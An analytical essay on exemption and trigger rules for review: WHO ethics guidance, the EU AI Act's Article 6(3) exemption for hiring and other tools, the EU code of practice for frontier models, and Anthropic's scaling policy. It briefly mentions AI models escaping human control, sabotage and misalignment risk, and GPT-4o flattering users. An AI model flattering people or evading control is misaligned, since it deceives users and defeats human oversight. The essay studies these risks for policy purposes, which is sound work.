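WHO's July 2026 guidance suggests one way to choose which AI-related health studies ethics committees should review, but explicitly does not prescribe the choice. The suggested approach is modelled on the EU AI Act's four levels of risk. Committees would scrutinise studies in the top two levels, while the others might still need some oversight, in a faster form. The approach doesn't specify how risky a study must be for each level, so two committees using it could still disagree, as the chairs in the 2002 survey did about MRI. WHO also suggests that committees could require an independent risk assessment, which would have been useful in Zurich, where the people who called the study low risk had run it themselves.

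The Facebook experiment exposed a different gap: no independent committee assessed it before it ran. Defining minimal risk would not close that gap. According to WHO, Facebook said it had conducted an internal review. Cornell University decided that it didn't need to review the study because the experiment had already taken place and Cornell's researcher was only analysing existing data. A company that develops and tests an AI system could divide the work with a university in the same way.

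Some universities have produced more practical rules. In August 2025, the University of Washington introduced guidance for medical research that divides AI studies into three stages. Studies in the first two, discovery and translation, develop and test a system without affecting anyone's care. These "tend to involve minimal risk" and can usually have expedited review. Studies in the third stage, deployment, are more likely to need review by the full board. NC State University's guidance is closer to the Zurich case because it covers AI that interacts with participants or manipulates their environment.

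Although the Washington stages also leave minimal risk undefined, reviewers can apply them by checking whether the system's output can affect a participant, without having to estimate a probability. By analogy, the Zurich experiment was in the deployment stage from its first comment. Washington's board also reviews only one stage at a time and requires a new submission for the next, so approval for early work doesn't permit a later trial on patients. A similar rule in Zurich would have required the researchers to resubmit the four studies to the committee once their details were settled. It would have worked only if the committee's decisions were binding and still applied after the lead researcher left.

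## The EU AI Act: exempting systems on the high-risk list

Under the EU's AI Act, as in the University of Washington's stages for AI studies, the requirements depend on what a system's output can affect. The Act's high-risk list covers fields such as hiring, credit and education, but a listed system can be exempt from most of the requirements for high-risk systems if it has little influence on decisions about people.

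### How the exemption works

A system can be high-risk under the Act for two reasons. It may be part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment under other EU laws. Or its use may be listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The Article 6(3) exemption is available only for the uses in Annex III.

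Before releasing a high-risk system, its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must manage its risks, document how it works and make human oversight possible. These duties make up the Act's full safety review, but outsiders rarely take part in it. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act, biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III whose assessment can involve an independent body. Providers of other Annex III systems, such as hiring tools, check their own compliance.

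Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no "significant risk of harm" to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A system qualifies by meeting any one of four conditions, all of which concern what it does. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that there is no separate assessment of harm, and that a system may qualify even if some risks remain. The Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, because an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

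The European Commission published this draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after its legal deadline, and took comments until 23 July. It planned to finish the guidelines by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The final version will not be legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

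### The four conditions

A system can qualify for exemption if it performs a narrow procedural task. The European Commission gives the example of software that sorts school applications by the grade each child is applying for, without judging the child. A visa system may also qualify if it turns scanned documents into text, files them in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. It would not qualify if it labelled some documents "useful" and others "less useful", because it would then be weighing the evidence.

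The exemption also covers a system that improves work a person has already finished, such as one that polishes the wording of a report. The improvement must not change anyone's rights or their legal or economic position. Software that proposes a substantially different decision from the one an official drafted is replacing the official's work.

Another condition covers software that detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as a teacher marking much more harshly this year than before. This condition gives AI the most influence of the four, because a person may change the marks after seeing the comparison. The Commission therefore requires that the teacher has finished marking, that the software points out and explains discrepancies but does not propose new marks, and that whoever reviews the marks looks at the work again instead of simply accepting the software's warning.

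Finally, a system can qualify by performing a preparatory task for a later assessment. For example, it might show a benefits officer the legal provisions and internal guidelines that apply to a type of claim. This is general information, and the officer still has to analyse the claim. Software that recommends a decision on a particular claim does not qualify, even if the officer is free to ignore the recommendation.

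A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The Commission gives the example of software that looks for inconsistencies in a company's past hiring decisions. It might be exempt as a pattern detector, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any prediction or judgement about them.

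The profiling rule applies only to uses on the list, so it does not make a film recommendation service high-risk. But many of the listed uses consist of evaluating people, and the rule leaves little room to exempt them. Modulos, a compliance company, concluded that the draft effectively ruled out the exemption for education systems that track learners' progress.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

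Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for a job and buys a tool that ranks them. A recruiter reads the top 40 and chooses whom to interview. The provider calls the tool "preparatory" because it ranks applicants before anyone has assessed them, and because the recruiter can open any application and ignore the ranking.

That description probably wouldn't exempt the tool, though it is fair in everyday English. Adding a human decision at the end doesn't make a system exempt. The European Commission lists a tool of this kind as high-risk even when recruiters can override its rankings, because they rely on those rankings as a main input. In this example, 360 people may lose their chance without anyone reading their applications. The tool also probably profiles the applicants, since it uses their personal data to judge how well they would do the job, and profiling alone would make it high-risk.

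The result changes if the tool does less.

| What the tool does | Likely result under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Converts CVs into a common format | Can be exempt as preparatory |
| Sorts degrees into standard categories without giving them any weight | Can be exempt as preparatory |
| Displays each person's employment history unaltered | May not be on the list at all |
| Searches for people who meet the recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist | High-risk |
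| Scores or ranks applicants for a recruiter to review | High-risk |

A provider could try to design a product that falls between these examples. Suppose the tool extracts each applicant's years of experience into a column, which the recruiter clicks to sort. The recruiter does the ranking, using facts the tool has presented. If the tool sorts the column automatically and shows 40 names per page, the result is much the same as the ranking tool's. The provider would have a reasonable case for exempting the first version and a weak one for the second, although they differ by one default setting.

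The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which depends on how the provider describes it, so the wording of sales material also matters, as it does for American wellness products. The European Commission tries to stop providers from using selective wording to avoid the high-risk list by considering the instructions, advertising and technical documents together. A line in the terms of service that forbids ranking applicants would not help a provider whose advertisements show recruiters using the system to rank them.

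A provider could also make the tool look harmless by splitting it into parts. One module could extract facts from CVs, a second could count how many job requirements each applicant meets, and a third could display the results in order. The provider might describe these separately as format conversion, categorisation and display. Under the draft guidelines, authorities would assess the modules as a single system if their combined output materially influences decisions about individuals. The extraction module could still be exempt if it were a genuinely separate product that did not feed the ranking.

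This works well when one company sells all the modules, but it is harder to apply when three companies sell one each and the employer connects them. Under the Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so the employer could become responsible for a system it does not realise it has created. AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks using other software, make such combinations easier to build. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that an agent's classification depends on its area of use, not its architecture, and advises providers to ask what their customers will use the agent for.

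### Who decides, and who can check

The Act lets providers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies for the exemption. A provider that wants the exemption must write an assessment before releasing the system, explaining its purpose, why it is on the high-risk list, which condition it meets and why it does not involve profiling. The provider does not need approval, but authorities can ask for the assessment at any time. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. Without registration, authorities might not know the system existed and would have no reason to ask for its assessment.

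The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the amending regulation, would have abolished registration for exempt systems. Parliament and the Council kept registration, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but reduced what providers must enter. The original list, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*, included a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the EU countries where the system was available, but the final text deletes both. According to the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, providers must still enter their contact details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the condition they rely on for the exemption.

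A rejected applicant could therefore learn from the database that a hiring tool is exempt as "preparatory", but not why its provider thinks so. Deleting the summary saves providers little work, because they still have to explain their reasons in the written assessment, and it makes it harder for journalists, researchers and competitors to spot a bad argument and report it. The public cannot see even the shortened entry for police and migration systems, because *Article 49* puts those entries in a closed section of the database.

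If an authority has sufficient reason to think that a provider has wrongly exempted a system, it can evaluate the system, reclassify it and require the provider to comply. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. A provider that made an honest mistake has a chance to correct it first, which is fair because the conditions are hard to interpret. But their vagueness also makes it difficult to prove that a provider acted in bad faith.

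The incentive to comply depends heavily on how many false exemptions the authorities find. Suppose, using invented figures, that compliance costs €300,000, that authorities catch 5 per cent of providers who falsely claim the exemption, and that those providers pay a €1 million fine and still have to comply. The expected cost of a false claim is 5 per cent of €1.3 million, or €65,000. Authorities would have to catch about 23 per cent of these providers before compliance became cheaper. Customers could help find false claims, and the Commission encourages them to check the database before they buy.

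### The new dates

The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). That was six days before the rules for Annex III systems would have started to apply.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by other EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

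The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities. The power to reclassify systems has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*. But the classification rules do not apply until December 2027, so authorities have little to enforce before then.

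The delay also enlarges a separate exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. A company could release its ranking tool in November 2027 and keep selling it without meeting any of the four conditions. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, but systems for private employers have no such deadline.

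How long this exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. Authorities would have to compare each update with the version on sale in December 2027, not with the previous version, to stop a provider from redesigning the tool in small steps while keeping the exemption.

### Whether companies can classify their own systems

In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) tested how well people in industry handle the Act's classification rules. They turned the rules into an online questionnaire and gave it to 78 employees of a global company with more than 100,000 staff. All three researchers are affiliated with Siemens.

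The first 11 participants each classified a real AI system from their own work while the researchers watched and sometimes helped. The systems included a chatbot for cybersecurity questions and software that looks for fights in video from trains. Only half of those who were later asked about their confidence and answered said they had felt confident using the questionnaire without support. The other 67 participants worked alone, and 21 of them (31 per cent) reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question about whether other EU product laws apply, which is unrelated to Article 6(3).

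The study does not report how many systems remained unclear or how many of the answers were correct. The 31 per cent figure may understate the problem, because people can misunderstand a rule without finding it difficult. The researchers give the example of "safety component", which the Act defines differently from the EU's machinery law. An engineer who knows the machinery definition could apply it confidently and get the wrong answer.

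The study also cannot show how consistently people apply the rules, because participants brought their own systems. The 2002 survey of ethics board chairs gave better evidence of consistency because all the chairs rated the same procedures. Researchers could run a similar test for the AI Act by giving several providers and national authorities the same 20 product descriptions and comparing their answers.

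Results may be better now, because participants in the study used definitions and examples more than any other kind of help, and the Commission's draft, which appeared after the study, contains many examples. Participants who could describe their system's purpose clearly were more confident, while those whose systems had many functions or were still in development often struggled. The exemption may therefore be easier to apply to a simple document sorter than to a general-purpose assistant.

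### Too easy to escape, or too broad

*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) predicts that Article 6(3) "could become an essential way to avoid the strict obligations" on high-risk systems. The main concern is that providers who classify their own systems have the same conflict of interest as American researchers who declare their own studies exempt. Those researchers usually have to do nothing more, but an AI provider must also write down its reasons and register the system, and it risks a fine. These safeguards could work if authorities regularly examined a sample of exempt systems, but they are weak if authorities wait for complaints, because a person whose application nobody read has no obvious way of knowing there is anything to complain about.

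Other critics think the Act covers too much. The law firm Osborne Clarke argues in *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the Commission's draft interprets the product assessment rules so broadly that substantially more systems will be high-risk. Lawmakers had a similar worry about the Act itself, so they narrowed the definition of a safety component in the amending regulation. Under the new definition, AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency counts only if its failure would endanger health or safety.

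These complaints are mostly about AI in products, where Article 6(3) does not apply. They are less convincing for Annex III, which lists specific uses and leaves out most AI in the eight areas. For example, it covers software that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals but not of companies. The list does include some tools that do little harm, such as one that ranks 12 applicants for a bakery job. Lawmakers could exempt very small uses like this, but they would need to limit the number of people affected, and none of the four conditions contains such a limit.

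### What the Act gains and loses without an everyday yardstick

Article 6(3) tests a system's function and potential for harm without comparing its risks to those of ordinary life. A provider does not have to show that its hiring tool is as safe as a human recruiter, and showing this would not help it qualify for the exemption. Elsewhere, the Act compares AI with other AI. To add a use to Annex III, the Commission must show that it poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) observes that neither the original impact assessment nor the Commission's later guidelines contain a specific method for calculating risk.

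One advantage is that existing unfairness cannot justify more unfairness. Suppose recruiters who read every application overlook 20 per cent of suitable applicants, and a ranking tool overlooks 15 per cent. An everyday-risk test based on ordinary hiring would exempt the tool. The more suitable applicants recruiters overlooked, the more an exempt tool could overlook, just as a relative standard permits more risk to children whose lives are already dangerous.

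Comparing error rates would also miss the effect of many employers using the same tool. If ten recruiters made independent mistakes, the chance that all ten would overlook a suitable applicant would be about 1 in 10 million. If ten employers used one tool that made the same mistake every time, the chance would be 15 per cent. Real recruiters share some prejudices, so the first figure is too low, but the difference would still be large. The Act requires the provider to examine the tool even though it makes fewer mistakes than a typical recruiter.

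The corresponding disadvantage is that the Act burdens the better option. An employer that uses the tool takes on duties it could avoid by returning to recruiters, who overlook more good applicants. If compliance is expensive, some employers will switch back, and applicants will be worse off.

The test also doesn't measure the total harm an exempt system does. The Commission accepts that software which flags incomplete visa forms for officials to return may be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. If such software handled a million applications a year and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, 10,000 people could face delays, and some might miss the start of a job or a university course. The software doesn't decide who gets a visa, but a late visa can be as useless as a refusal. A full review might find the fault cheaply, which would make it worth holding under the cost rule.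 The bakery's ranking tool, by contrast, needs a review even though that review could cost more than all the harm the tool might do.

Another gap concerns systems that harm people without deciding anything about them. A chatbot for everyday conversation is not on the high-risk list, so a provider that makes it warmer does not need Article 6(3) to avoid the high-risk duties. Emotion recognition is on the list only when it uses biometric data such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, so software that infers someone's mood from the content of their messages is not covered. The chatbot could still become high-risk if its provider advertised it for every purpose without consistently excluding uses such as hiring, but the reason would be the possible effect on job applicants, not on a user in crisis. The EU also has duties that do not depend on Annex III for the general-purpose models behind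 such chatbots, and a code of practice on how to meet them.

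## Frontier AI models: which new models get a full assessment

A developer of general-purpose AI may release several models in a year. Some are far more capable than earlier models, while others are only cheaper or faster, and assessing each one from scratch would repeat a lot of work. Regulators and developers therefore compare a new model with an earlier one, usually the developer's own. The comparison matters most for frontier models, the most capable of their time, because a mistake about one could do the most damage.

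### The EU's rule for similar models

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but regulators will presume that companies following the code comply with the AI Act, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In a talk, *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), Siméon Campos, founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories. Meta had not signed.

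Before putting such a model on the market, a signatory must identify and analyse the model's systemic risks and reduce any that are unacceptable. The signatory must always consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The full text, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lightens these duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

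An earlier model can become a reference only if its developer has put it through the full process, found its risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office, or if it was on the market before the code appeared. In both cases, the company making the comparison must also know the earlier model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must then pass a separate comparison with the reference model for each systemic risk. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. The new model's scores on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, although the developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards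 that could materially raise the risk.

| Duty | Most models under the code | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks before release | Required | Required, but the developer can reuse earlier work that still applies |
| Report to the AI Office | Required | Required, with a justification of the comparison |
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model | Required, unless the developer cannot find qualified ones | Not required |
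| Give outside evaluators free access after release | Required | Not required |
| Update the report every six months | Required for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Not required if the model is similar for every risk identified |
| Publish a summary of the report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required |

The exemption therefore removes mostly outside scrutiny and leaves much of the internal work in place. It can still save a lot of time, since the code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Campos gives a good example of when the saving is justified. Suppose Anthropic trains a large model, Opus, and two smaller ones, Sonnet and Haiku. If Anthropic shows that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it can concentrate its effort on Opus.

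The weakness is that the developer makes the comparison before any outsider has tested the new model, and the result determines whether outsiders test it. The AI Office can examine the justification, but the public may never see it. CSET criticised the code's limited publication duty for greatly reducing public scrutiny of companies' safety practices.

The provision for models already on the market resembles the American rule that let manufacturers compare a medical device with anything sold before May 1976. The EU version is safer in one respect, because a developer cannot compare its model with an old one that it has reason to think dangerous. The provision is also becoming less important, because developers have released much stronger models since mid-2025, when the leading models included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. The newer models could not pass a comparison with those.

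### Whether small steps can add up

Suppose a developer fully assesses model A and then releases model B as similarly safe. The code is unclear on whether the developer can compare model C with B.

B can serve as a reference for C only if B has "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". The code's wording suggests that it has not. If A later loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another reference for B or to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the process, which implies that B's process was incomplete. The developer could argue that B did complete the process, because the rule on outside evaluation has an exception for similar models and B met it.

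The second reading fits the wording better, but no clause expressly forbids chains. If the AI Office allowed them, the minor increases that a developer disregards at each step could add up, as small increases in risk can from one medical device to the next. The total increase would stay minor if every new model had to match one that had received the full assessment. One sentence of guidance would settle the question.

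The question will affect more companies if the code's scope grows. The chairs who led the drafting said in a statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the text, that they had assumed the code would cover only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed the computing threshold within a few years. Unless the European Commission raises the threshold, many developers of ordinary models will have a strong reason to look for a reference model.

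### Anthropic's trigger

Companies also write their own rules about when to assess a new model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had a *Responsible Scaling Policy* for catastrophic risks since 2023. Under the version that took effect in March 2025, the company first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment.

That phrase had a numerical definition. A model qualified if its results on automated tests in risky domains corresponded to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute combines the amount of computation used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. A model below both limits needed no further testing unless the staff member responsible for the policy asked for it.

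This trigger prevented small steps from adding up indefinitely, because the model used for comparison stayed the same until the next comprehensive assessment. If three successive models each had 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before, the third would have 4.1 times as much as the original and would need the assessment. The six-month limit was a useful backstop too. Anthropic's current policy uses a ninefold increase in a year to illustrate a normal rate of progress. At that rate a fourfold increase takes between seven and eight months, so the time limit would apply first.

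In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped the numbers. The new version, 3.0, introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to cover all its publicly available models. A new model gets a separate analysis between reports only if it is "significantly more capable" than the models it is compared with. Anthropic later changed the comparison models, and the current wording is in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

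| Version | Comparator | Step that triggers an assessment or analysis | If the step is smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The last model to receive a comprehensive assessment | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | No further testing necessary |
| February 2026 | Models in the latest Risk Report | "Significantly more capable" | Wait for the next Risk Report |
| July 2026 | All models whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | "Significantly more capable" | Wait for the next Risk Report |

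A model below the current trigger is still assessed, but later. Each Risk Report may describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date might not be covered for about seven months.

The current wording also leaves some doubt about which models a new model can be compared with. It refers to models for which Anthropic has analysed risks from chemical and biological weapons, misalignment "or" automated research. Read literally, this would allow a new model whose main advance is in AI research to be compared with one that Anthropic had analysed only for weapons risks. The EU code avoids this by requiring a separate comparison for each risk.

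The EU comparison also includes a model's tendencies and safeguards, while Anthropic's trigger for public releases depends on capability alone. A model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered its users after an update in April 2025.

Anthropic has a separate trigger for models it uses internally. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of models it has already analysed. A company can use a powerful model for research long before selling it, so a rule that covered only public releases would miss an important source of risk. The gap would be especially large during a pause in the general release of new advanced models, like the one at Anthropic that Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced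 AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November. But the 30 days begin when Anthropic makes its determination about the risk, so a slow decision delays the deadline.

### Who applies the trigger, and who can rewrite it

Under both the EU code and Anthropic's policy, the developer decides whether its own model is a large enough advance to need more scrutiny, which creates the conflict of interest that usually comes with self-classification.

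The judgement is becoming harder even for a developer that wants to make it honestly. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If it could, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case about the risks of misalignment. The company admitted that this ability was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for any frontier model "clearly exceeding" the capabilities of Opus 4.5. Doing the extra work in a doubtful case is sensible, although the company must also judge what counts as "clearly exceeding".

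Other developers have published their assessments late. Campos said that Google released Gemini 2.5 long before its system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, and that OpenAI did the same with its deep research tool. He did not know whether Google had run the tests before the release and was still reviewing the results internally, and other outsiders could not tell either.

A developer can also change its own trigger. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last six months of that period. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the company's directors. Anthropic publishes each new version by the day it takes effect, with a list of changes.

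Some revisions have loosened a requirement soon after it became inconvenient. In 2024 Anthropic finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. The delay was trivial, and the company plausibly explained that the shorter interval had forced its teams to rush. But a new model could now go twice as long without a comprehensive assessment.

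A change in May 2025 is more troubling. Anthropic narrowed its security standard for its more dangerous models to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. According to Campos, it did so ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said the threats in question did not depend much on insiders stealing the model. Campos thought this might be part of the reason, but suspected the company had also found the original standard too hard to meet in time. He still thought it was better to change the standard openly than to break it.

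The EU code may not prevent such last-minute adjustments. CSET argued that it does, because companies must define acceptable risk in advance, but a signatory can update its framework if it records the reasons and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days. These conditions make a convenient change visible to a regulator but do not prevent it. A stronger rule would apply any looser trigger only to models whose training began after the change.

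There is also a good argument for letting developers revise their rules. Anthropic found that some of its detailed testing requirements went out of date as research advanced, and a company that could never change a bad test would waste effort on it. A developer could also evade a precise limit by stopping at 3.9 times the effective compute. But outsiders who have the figures can check whether a company has passed a fourfold limit, which they can't do if the limit is a "significant" step.

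### Pointing to competitors

A developer may also defend a release on the grounds of marginal risk, arguing that its model adds little danger because similar models are already available. In its earlier policies, Anthropic committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. It dropped that unconditional commitment in its 2026 policy, reasoning that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

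The argument can be correct for each company and still fail for the industry. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models, and a terrorist needs only one of them to build a weapon. If one company withdrew its model, the terrorist would use another, so each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero. But if all five withdrew their models, the terrorist would have none. An exemption based on marginal risk would let all five companies skip review.

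Marginal risk is a weaker defence when the danger comes from the model itself. If each of the five models independently had a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one would escape would be 4.9 per cent. Withdrawing one model would reduce it to 3.9 per cent, so each company's model adds almost a percentage point of risk even with four others in use.

If Anthropic concludes that the risk from the whole industry is high, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a Risk Report, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve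 it when marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision.

These approvals make it harder for one or two executives to rely on a convenient comparison. But the board is still responsible for the company's success, and the policy doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk has played a major role. The trust can also require an outside review of a Risk Report, although Anthropic may keep that review private. Unless the trust requires a review, Anthropic must get one only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

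Anthropic has also committed to more caution in some situations that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a model above that research threshold, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. These promises address the worry about unilateral restraint, but both depend on knowing what competitors are doing in secret.

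The EU code mostly prevents developers from using competitors' models as safety references. A developer needs enough information about a reference model to carry out the full assessment itself, including access to the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A developer automatically has this for its own models but would rarely have it for a competitor's.

The code does use a competitor comparison for security, exempting developers from protecting a model against theft if it is less capable than one that anybody can download. This is reasonable for theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one. But the limit rises whenever someone releases a more capable downloadable model, even if that release was reckless. The code also doesn't explain how to classify a model that is less capable overall but better at, say, designing viruses.

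### How large is a small step?

All these rules depend on being able to measure how much two models differ. An exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 showed how difficult that is.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to compare developers' models and published OpenAI's own measurements, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Let p₁ to p_N be the probabilities that the model gave to the N words, or parts of words, that actually came next. Its loss is

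L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

and its perplexity is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower figure means better prediction.

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the proposal as a shared yardstick for the industry. Companies would set limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each one until they could better understand and monitor AI. A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). These would be upper limits, not exemption thresholds, but a regulator would need the same kind of measurement to decide which new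 models were similar enough to skip review.

Perplexity is useful because it is a single number that a developer can calculate early. Mowshowitz thought it was a good candidate for one of several measures. He quoted a commenter from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who preferred it to counting computation because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from using computation more efficiently.

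Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it alone. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage where it learns to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as an assistant. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities. Kaplan also thought loss was easy to game, and warned that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and make its model far more capable afterwards.

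Even when a change is measured accurately, it can be unclear whether it counts as small. Suppose that loss is proportional to effective compute raised to the power −0.05, and that a model starts with a loss of 2. A fourfold increase in effective compute, the step that triggered a comprehensive assessment at Anthropic in 2025, would reduce the loss by about 7 per cent and the perplexity by about 13 per cent. A developer could therefore describe the same step as a 300 per cent increase in effective compute or a 7 per cent decrease in loss.

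Neither figure measures what new things the model can do. Suppose a dangerous project has ten stages, and the model must succeed at every one. If its chance of success at each stage rises modestly, from 80 to 90 per cent, its chance of finishing the project more than triples, from about 11 to 35 per cent.

The EU code relies on quick tests of capability, which capture the effects of reinforcement learning but have statistical problems of their own. If two equally capable models take ten independent tests and ties are rare, the newer one has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring no higher on any of them, so a developer could hardly ever use the exemption without some margin of error. But a margin also makes it easier for more capable models to qualify. Even without one, a model that truly answers 53 per cent of questions correctly has about a 17 per cent chance of scoring no higher on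 a single 500-question test than a model that answers 50 per cent correctly. The code requires developers to allow for such uncertainty with a wide safety margin but doesn't specify how wide.

Proposed laws would depend on similar measurements. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, which would require a definition of "much stronger". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring the development process as well, including how much AI research AI itself performs and how well people oversee AI agents. These measures could reveal that progress is speeding up even when no single model looks like a large step, but they could not show whether a particular model is safe enough to skip review.

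### A small chance of catastrophe

The main objection to an everyday-risk test for frontier models is that ordinary life has no risk comparable to a small chance of catastrophe, and better measurement would not resolve this.

Suppose a model has a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone on Earth. Each person's annual risk of death from the model is then 1 in a million, a quarter of the risk that Wendler and his co-authors estimated for one of the riskier car trips an older teenager takes. A test of individual risk would therefore exempt the model.

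Adding up the risk to everyone helps, but it doesn't distinguish a small chance of killing everyone at once from a steady number of deaths each year. If an AI model has a 1 in a million chance per year of killing all 8 billion people, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths a year. A consumer product that gave each person an independent 1 in a million chance of death each year would have the same expected toll, but it would kill about 8,000 people every year, and regulators could investigate the deaths and withdraw it. The AI model would probably kill nobody for a very long time, and if it did cause the catastrophe, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

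The method that Rid, Emanuel and Wendler proposed for medical research has the opposite problem. It compares the chance of each harm with the chance of an equally severe harm in everyday life, and the highest level on its scale is the death of one person. No everyday activity, such as driving or skiing, could kill millions, so the permitted chance of that harm would be zero, and a model with any conceivable route to catastrophe would fail. Depending on how a regulator states the risk, an everyday-risk test could therefore exempt almost every frontier model or almost none.

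The risk of nuclear war or a pandemic would be a poor benchmark for a new model, even though people already live with it. Governments try to reduce these dangers, and a limit based on them would rise as the world became more dangerous. A natural hazard such as a large asteroid would be a fairer comparison because nobody chose it, but its probability is so low that no developer could show that a new model's risk was lower.

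Comparing a model with its predecessors may not avoid the problem, because the absence of a global catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the earlier models were low-risk. If a hundred models were each used for a year without a catastrophe, that record would still be consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a yearly risk of about 3 per cent per model.

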